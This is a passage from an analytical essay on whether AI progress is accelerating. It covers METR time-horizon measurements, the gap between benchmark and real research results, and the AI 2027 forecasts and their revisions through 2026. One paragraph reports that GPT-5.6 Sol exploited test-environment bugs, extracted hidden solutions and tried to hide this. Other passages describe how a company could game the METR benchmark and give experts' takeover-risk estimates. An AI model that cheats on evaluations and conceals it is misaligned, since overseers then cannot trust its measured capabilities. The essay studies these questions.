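| 0.1 | 10% | 71 | 32 months | 65 months |

Many small improvements reveal an explosion sooner than a few large ones, because random variation in the waits between them averages out faster. Later waits are also much more informative than early ones, because the two kinds of growth look almost identical at first and diverge further with each improvement. Twice as many waits therefore provide about eight times as much evidence.

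Li and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrations, and a real observer would need more data. The formula assumes the observer already knows how often improvements arrived at the start and how much each would speed up the next. An observer who had to estimate the starting rate from the same data would need roughly 1.6 times as many improvements. The λ−β of 0.39 also assumes AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, the speed-up from each improvement should be smaller, and so harder to detect.

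Real observers also cannot see each improvement as it happens. They see new models, experiments and papers, and often cannot tell which of these contain an advance. Li and colleagues give an example from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced, and a day later it withdrew three after someone found a sign error. Anyone counting each manuscript as an idea would have had to correct the count the next day, and checking the rest will take much longer.

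The AECI chart is even less suitable for this test, because it includes few models and nobody has established how many points correspond to a doubling of A. The formula also compares only two possibilities, steady growth and growth that keeps accelerating. Anthropic's data suggest a third, in which progress sped up once and then continued at the new rate. An analyst comparing 2026 with 2024 could easily mistake this for an explosion. Telling them apart requires looking for further acceleration after October 2025, which leaves about a year of data. METR saw some evidence that certain growth rates had recently risen again, and warns that it may have given that evidence too little weight.

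### What would decide each claim

Anthropic's next few models should show whether its progress has really become about twice as fast. If AECI keeps rising by nearly 30 points a year without another unusually large training run, the jump at Mythos cannot explain the steeper trend. If the rate falls back towards 15, the jump probably explains most of the change. Analysts would also need to measure messier work, to check that the gains are not limited to tasks a computer can grade. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

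The best way to find out whether AI is the cause would be an experiment. A company could randomly assign research projects to teams using its newest model or one from a year earlier, and have blinded reviewers judge the results. The projects would have to be long enough to include waiting for experiments, because a test of coding speed alone would miss the main bottleneck. Comparing companies could also help. A second acceleration at OpenAI, without a new training method to explain it, would support METR's account. If OpenAI's agents kept improving but its overall pace did not, nostalgebraist's explanation would become more likely.

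Companies keep buying chips, which makes it harder to test whether the loop can sustain itself. The clearest evidence would come from a company that held its staff and computing power constant for a year and recorded how long each doubling in software efficiency took. Competition makes this unlikely, so researchers would probably have to adjust for the added chips and staff instead. If, after that adjustment, several doublings in a row each took less time than the one before, that would be strong evidence for a self-sustaining loop. If each took longer even as AI did more of the work, Naam's argument would look much stronger.

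Only the companies have these records, but they could publish them later. A training method worth hiding today may be common knowledge in a year or two, so Anthropic and METR could agree to release the redacted evidence after a fixed delay. Outsiders could then check whether METR's guess of 80% was reasonable.

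## Whether present tests can track progress towards superintelligence

Most public evidence of faster progress at Anthropic comes from benchmarks, as do many of the curves that forecasters extend towards AGI and superintelligence. These curves are useful for forecasting only if benchmark scores keep a steady relation to the event being forecast. People disagree about whether the scores have that relation to real research work, let alone to superintelligence.

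### How METR turns test results into hours

Once AI systems score nearly full marks on a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer show whether a new system is better than the last. Researchers then write a harder one, but its scores aren't comparable with those on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that we can't forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2035, because nobody has written tests hard enough to challenge them. METR's solution was to place every task on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

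METR times people on the tasks, or estimates how long they would take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the same form as Elo's rating formula, with tasks in place of opponents:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a system with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes.

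According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 raised this to about 4 minutes. METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two points fix the curve's slope, b, at about 0.58, which puts the 95% horizon at about 2 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 7 seconds. The last two figures are extrapolations and the true values could be quite different, but they show how much an estimate in hours depends on accepting failure half the time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, made this complaint about Claude Mythos, for which nobody had published results at 95% or 99%.

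### Where the scale runs out

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five tasks in the collection are meant to take 16 hours or longer. METR therefore considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level.

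The estimates had become very uncertain even below this ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, but she still concluded that her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year was much too cautious. An estimate this uncertain can be enough to show that a forecast is too low, but it is much less useful for choosing between two high forecasts.

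Changing the tasks also changed the trend. When METR moved to the larger collection, its horizon estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 100-fold at the first rate and about 300-fold at the second. METR thinks the new collection is better, but says that without a rigid rule for selecting tasks, each update slightly changes what it measures.

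Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that the scale was arbitrary because a system's horizon depends on which tasks are chosen. How long people take to count the words in a passage, for example, depends mostly on its length. A researcher could probably assemble one set of counting and question-answering tasks on which GPT-4 succeeded half the time at tasks that take people 30 seconds, and another on which it did so at tasks that take them 20 minutes. This is a strong objection to treating a horizon as the length of task that AI can do in general. It is a weaker objection to a trend measured on a fixed set of tasks, since even a badly chosen set can show that newer systems are better. The trend becomes less reliable when the set changes or when companies train their systems for it.

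*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, explains how a company could do this. At the time, only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. Many of these were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, and the post notes that a public document described each of them. A company could buy or generate similar tasks for training without seeing the test itself. It might do so without intending to game the test, because it wants to sell systems that are good at cybersecurity and machine learning.

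AI systems can also cheat during the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR estimated its horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how those attempts were treated. The two estimates differ by more than four doublings, which is over a year of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days. METR considered none of its estimates reliable, so it had to rely on other evidence to judge that the model was not far above its rivals and would not make fully automated AI research possible.

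### What the tasks leave out

When the best AI systems had a time horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why people still needed to write their own emails if AI could do most one-hour tasks. It argued that people's failure to make full use of AI could explain only part of this.

Another part of the explanation is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had already described. A computer can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working with or competing against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Witkin also criticises METR for timing a very small and unrepresentative group of people, drawn from its researchers' peers. If those people were unusually slow or fast, every horizon would be wrong by a similar factor,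 but this alone would not change the rate of growth.

METR tried to measure how much the tidiness of its tasks matters by rating the longer ones for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Performance had improved at a fairly similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks, which is some evidence that the trend would carry over to real work, but the comparison covers only the lower half of the scale.

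### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

AI companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) described how often coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. It grouped the rest by how long they would probably take a person. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

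An update with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single horizon for "AI research" averages over these differences, so it would change if researchers handed over more monitoring and less coding, even if the agents' abilities stayed the same.

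In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared data on real tasks with the benchmark curves. He calculated that AI agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. The corresponding benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours. The estimate in the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high.

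Forecasters estimated the nine- and six-hour figures from newer models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not by timing agents on tasks of that length. Among the models METR tested, each extra five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon, and forecasters used this rule to convert the newer scores into hours. Part of the gap could therefore come from applying the rule to models beyond those it was based on. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because METR measured an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview early in the year, which is already 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI in the autumn.

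### How much of the gap is a matter of definition

METR's human times are for a generally skilled programmer who is new to the task. An engineer might need half an hour to fix a fault in software they wrote, while such a programmer would need five hours. Naam reports that METR put this difference at up to tenfold, and that AI 2027 had openly allowed for a large gap between benchmark times and real ones.

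If the whole tenfold difference applies, benchmark estimates exceed the real figures by factors of about 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google once both measure task length by the same people's working time. Measured in doublings, nearly two-thirds of the gap would then come from the difference in definitions. This part of the gap still matters to anyone forecasting the automation of AI research, because AI would have to replace the experts. A forecaster who says that AI will do "month-long tasks" by some date has to specify who would take a month to do them.

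Ambiguous requests probably explain some of the rest. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions, while a researcher may ask an agent to "find out why the run is slow" without mentioning a decision from last week's meeting. Suppose one request in ten is impossible for any agent to get right. An agent must then succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, this would cut the measured 80% horizon to less than a third of its true length. Naam was therefore right to adjust for such requests, but his result depends quite heavily on how many he assumes.

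It also isn't obvious that 80% is the right level. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the updated chart, suggested that reliability matters most when failure has serious consequences or success is hard to check. If a researcher can tell within a minute whether an agent's code works, even a 50% success rate saves a lot of time. Checking is often harder than that. OpenAI's researchers report that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

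### When a gap is more than a delay

People who extrapolate the benchmark curves can reply, as Naam himself points out, that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings if horizons keep doubling. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap means that performance on real work reaches any given level about 20 months after performance on benchmarks does. A 20-month error is serious in a forecast for next year but minor in one for 2045.

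This reply assumes that the gap stays the same size. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when agents will reach 80% success on tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours. If the starting point is a benchmark horizon of nine hours that doubles every four months, the answer is nearly a year and a half. If it is 16 minutes and the rate is the same, the answer is about three years. If the horizon on real work doubled only every eight months, it would take more than six years, and the gap would keep widening. Data on the present gap cannot show which of the last two cases is correct.

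Naam argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than either the extrapolated METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. If this continued for several years, it would be a strong reason to distrust dates based on benchmarks, but so far the data cover only a few months and one company.

The conclusion may also depend on the success rate he chose. We can roughly check this by placing OpenAI's two groups of tasks at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through each month's success rates.

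| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks (rough calculation) | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents' time horizons on real work seem to be growing almost as fast as on the benchmarks at 50% success, but much more slowly at 80%. The calculation is crude, since only two points determine each curve and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. But the pattern makes sense if agents are getting better at difficult work while still failing some easy tasks because of a missing file or an unclear request, for example. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* saw something similar in METR's results. The 50% and 80% horizons had long grown together, but the 50% horizon had recently grown faster, which some of METR's staff attributed to noise.

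OpenAI's trend also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement. But as researchers come to trust their agents, they may also delegate harder or less clearly described tasks of the same length, and the success rate would then understate progress. This could partly explain Naam's growing gap.

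### One model, two scores

Even when the tasks stay fixed, a model's score depends on the software around it, called a harness. The harness controls what the model sees, which tools it can use, and how it keeps track of earlier steps. When METR moved its tests to new software in January, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old software and the new. The 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6 minutes with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this is noise, but GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, did significantly better across the tasks with the old software. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the harness made some difference to those two models.

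To judge whether one model is better than another, testers should give both the same harness. But a forecaster who wants to know what a company could do with its model needs the score from the best harness available, because the company will use the best software it has. The same model might score 60% with a standard harness and 95% with one its maker designed for it. If a forecaster plotted a standard-harness score from the spring and a company-harness score from the autumn, the trend would combine progress in models with the effect of changing the harness.

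### A ruler marked in human hours

Benchmark designers can add harder questions as long as people can still answer them. Superintelligence is by definition far above the best people. At that level, METR's scale has too few long tasks and, more seriously, no clear way to assign a human time to some tasks. If an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century, it is unclear whether the human time should be a hundred years, the combined working hours of everyone who tried, or no number at all. Large projects pose a milder version of this problem, because extra people cannot simply replace extra years.

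A long time horizon also does not imply superhuman quality, because METR's tasks have a pass mark that a competent person can reach. A system that passed every year-long task might write software no better than a good engineer's, though perhaps far faster and more cheaply. To infer superintelligence, a forecaster would need evidence that the work was much better than any person's, which a pass mark cannot provide.

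Chess avoids both problems because programs can play one another. Their ratings kept rising after they had passed every human player, and no one had to estimate how long a person would need to find the same moves. Some research tasks have similarly open-ended scores. Engineers can measure how fast a program runs or how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard, and can keep doing so long after AI systems have beaten the best human result. These scores reach a limit only when no better performance is possible, but each covers only a narrow skill.

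No such score exists for deciding which research is worth doing. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who work on the main stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers in other areas still credited people with all the main ideas. These are recollections from a small number of staff, but they concern a part of research that METR's tasks barely cover. An AI system would have to take over this part before the growth equation's assumption of full automation held.

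### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

The most useful step would be for a company to save a random sample of the requests its researchers made in one month, along with the files the agents had at the time, and test every later model on it. Changes in what researchers choose to delegate would then not affect the trend. If the horizon on this sample doubled about as fast as METR's, the gap would be a delay, as the forecasters say. If it grew much more slowly at both 50% and 80% success, Naam would be right that the benchmarks are misleading about the rate of progress as well as the level. The company would have to keep the sample out of its training data and have people check the AI classifier's verdicts.

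Timing both the company's own experts and skilled outside programmers on some of those requests would show how much of the gap comes from whose time is measured. At present the tenfold figure is only an upper estimate. METR could also time people on more long tasks, but even with only one person per task, a hundred month-long tasks would take about 16,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. AI systems might master the tasks before the people had finished.

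For research that no test can score, companies could measure how much their staff would give up to keep their AI systems. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher said they would trade 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. This share can keep rising after every benchmark is saturated, but people may answer carelessly when nothing is at stake. A company could make the choice real by letting some teams exchange part of their computing budget for access to a newer model, then comparing how much each team achieved.

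Naam could compare only OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released similarly detailed data. He wants companies to compete over how much they publish. Agreeing on a common method would help at least as much. OpenAI changed its method between September and November, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference between 16 and 9 minutes is due to the agents rather than to how each company counts.

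## From a detailed scenario to a dated forecast

METR's time horizons are also an input to AI 2027, the best-known scenario of very rapid progress. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. AI 2027 describes, month by month, how AI could develop from unreliable assistants into superintelligence by around the end of 2027. Readers can picture each step, which makes the whole story easier to believe, but psychologists have found that vivid detail is a poor guide to probability.

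### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction effect.

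Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a 1982 conference on forecasting, Tversky and Kahneman asked some participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine, but adding a condition cannot make an outcome more likely.

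A long scenario adds many conditions. If each step has an 80% chance, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance with five steps and about an 11% chance (0.8^10) with ten. Even at 90% a step, a ten-step scenario has only a 35% chance.

### When multiplying the steps misleads

The same arithmetic can make almost anything look improbable. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance, but he won. Yudkowsky uses this example to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived three stages has probably shown that he has strong support, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start.

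People make this mistake when they multiply the chances of each step as they look today, instead of the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI systems can learn to do research easily. If they can, each of ten steps has a 98% chance, and if they can't, each has a 26% chance. Each step then has an overall chance of 80%, and multiplying those together gives about 11%. But the chance of all ten happening is about 61%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

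A forecaster who considers only one story also ignores other ways to reach the same outcome. If five independent routes could lead to superintelligence, and each has an 11% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 44%. If the routes are not independent, for example because a chip shortage would block all five, the figure could be much closer to 11%.

So neither counting a scenario's steps nor pointing out that other routes exist is enough to settle whether it is credible. The exact events of AI 2027 will almost certainly not happen, but its forecast could still be right without them. Like every route to an intelligence explosion, it does require AI systems to become good enough at research, and this to speed up progress enormously.

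### What AI 2027 claimed

In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding and then uses its AI systems to automate the rest of its research. Most of the intelligence explosion happens in 2027. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity around 2030.

Scott Alexander explained the scenario's purpose in an interview with Patel (Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*). Leaders of AI companies were predicting superintelligence within about five years, and people who had used only chatbots could not see how that might happen. Alexander and his co-authors wanted to supply the missing steps. They also wanted to be right, although Alexander said the usual outcome for such a forecast was "being totally humiliated".

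The year in the title was earlier than the team's median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team had later medians, some in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

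Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). That describes the story fairly, but the dates came from separate models, which critics also have to examine.

### How the models produced dates

The first milestone was a "superhuman coder", which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines as a system that can do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system would not have to choose which experiments to run. *Timelines Forecast* dated this milestone in part by extending METR's trend. It chose a time horizon at which a system would probably qualify, counted the doublings needed to reach it, and estimated how long they would take.

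A second model covered the takeoff, the period between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. For each later milestone, the authors estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it and divided that time by how much AI would be speeding up research at that point. For example, a step that would take people ten years takes six months if research is going 20 times as fast.

The first model's results depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The model gives substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The table shows the difference this makes if the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

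| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 42 months | 28 months |
| Ten working years | 73 months | 37 months |

On the accelerating curve, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the forecast always comes out at under four years, whatever horizon the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs.

titotal's *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025) argued that there was little evidence for the accelerating shape, and that it made the predicted date depend surprisingly little on how capable AI systems already were. titotal also found that a graph the AI 2027 team had shared publicly did not match their model. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, accepted that the graph was wrong but defended the shape. He argued that a system that can complete a five-year project probably needs few new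 skills to complete a ten-year one, and that a system that could do everything people can do would have no maximum task length.

Lifland's argument is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it doesn't show when or by how much. The data so far don't help much either. Epoch AI found that on three measures of capability, two separate straight trends predicted new data better than any other curve it tried, which looks more like a single change of speed than continuous acceleration.

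A model can have the right structure and still give a date that is wrong by decades. Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* report estimated how much computing power it would take to train AGI and when companies would have it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with anticipating the present boom, but considers its central date, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late. A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* attributes the error to one input. Cotra had estimated that better algorithms would make computing power 30% more effective each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Over ten years, the gain would be about 59,000-fold at 200% a year, compared with 14-fold at 30%.

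The AI Futures Project replaced its models in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the new version put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

### Marking the scenario

A detailed scenario has an advantage over a bare date because people can start checking it almost immediately. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

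The individual results behind this average varied widely. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories also changed the result, giving a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

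AI's effect on the speed of research was much further behind. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, it was only 17% of what they had predicted. The 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which reflects real use, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025, so the scenario had started from too high a figure.

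The objection is serious because an intelligence explosion depends on faster research rather than revenue or data centres. The predictions for 2025 mainly tested whether existing trends would continue, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence for the scenario's intelligence explosion in 2027.

The authors nevertheless used the grade to make a new forecast. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

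### The forecasts move through 2026

Most of the group's forecasts in 2026 were for an "automated coder", a slightly less demanding milestone than a superhuman coder. An automated coder exists once the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows how the two authors' medians changed.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
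|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In January, the press reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. HotNews.ro wrote that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. Within three months the forecasts were moving back towards the original dates.

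Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend and newly tested models had kept up with it. He also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. This second change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, not a measurement of progress towards it, but it alone brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

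By August, the group had become unhappy with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. Disagreement about the shape of the curve could also lead to "vastly different predictions". They preferred a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assumed the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

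Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table repeats the calculation with other values he considered.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Date for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
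| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | April 2030 |

Staff estimated in the survey how much faster AI made them, which people judge badly. The lower bound came from a METR study that probably underestimated the speedup. The equation is simple and reasonable, but its inputs are uncertain enough to change the result by three years.

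The full model allows for AI speeding up its own progress, and the authors ran it three ways, starting from uplift, revenue or time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo was struck by how closely the three results agreed and became somewhat more confident. But all three shared the rest of the model, so an error there would have affected them all. The authors also acknowledged they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

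Other people got later dates from similar reasoning. In February, METR published Kwa's simplified, eight-parameter version of the model, which predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032. The authors' own ranges were also very wide. Lifland, for example, gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

### November's surprise

On 10 November, five days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, the group changed its forecast again. Its new milestone was the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a SAR in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance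 that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

From METR's figures, the forecasters calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A LessWrong reader of the February grading had asked whether the forecasts might change suddenly, and nine months later they did.

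The group then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
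| Use Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste here means skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Where the table gives two dates, they come from different assumptions within the same method. The results range from February 2027 to mid-2028, a narrow spread for forecasts of this kind. But nearly all the methods use information from Anthropic, and several use METR's report directly. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, many of these dates would be too early.

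The earliest date deserves the most suspicion. It comes from discarding every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The August model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the date relies on the model's least expected results. In the typical remaining simulation, AI had already matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. Preliminary tests cited by Brendan Halstead give this some support, since Claude Opus 5 equalled human experts on research problems with checkable answers. However, OpenAI's researchers still credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind that autumn's models. The simulations gave later dates when they also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

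People who accepted METR's report drew different conclusions from it. TheZvi put the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little below 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Naam, whose figures on real research tasks appeared the same month, thought recent forecasts of imminent superintelligence were badly wrong (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

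### Christiano's forecast without a model

Paul Christiano reached a similarly early date without a detailed model. He helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, later led safety work at the American government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a November interview with Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down. His reasons, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), were that AI systems had done much better than he expected at research in mathematics and computer science, and that METR had reported the acceleration at Anthropic. He added that the clearest mistake in his past predictions was expecting slower progress.

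In a lecture in Toronto that month, he compared AI research with mathematics, as Patel does. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than people had made in the previous decade. He accepted that AI research is messier and depends more on computing power, but said companies are trying much harder to automate it.

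In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says that no quantitative model or reference class could put a number on the risk of AI taking control, and that any figure, including his own, is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree and conclude that governments should ignore the figure, whereas Christiano concludes that governments should act immediately.

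Changes in his estimates of that risk are also easy to misread. In September, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In November, he said the chance of a takeover was "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. For a world with realistic policies, he called the risk exceptionally high but gave no number, so the two figures do not show how far he moved.

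Christiano and the AI Futures Project were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement is only limited confirmation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence.

### Learning from evidence, or fitting the latest news?

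On a favourable reading, the forecasters did what they should, moving their dates later when progress seemed slow and earlier when it seemed fast. They also published their definitions, ranges and mistakes. Someone who gave a result less than a 4% chance and then saw strong evidence for it should change their mind considerably. If the forecasters had kept their August dates, it would have been hard to see what evidence could change their minds.

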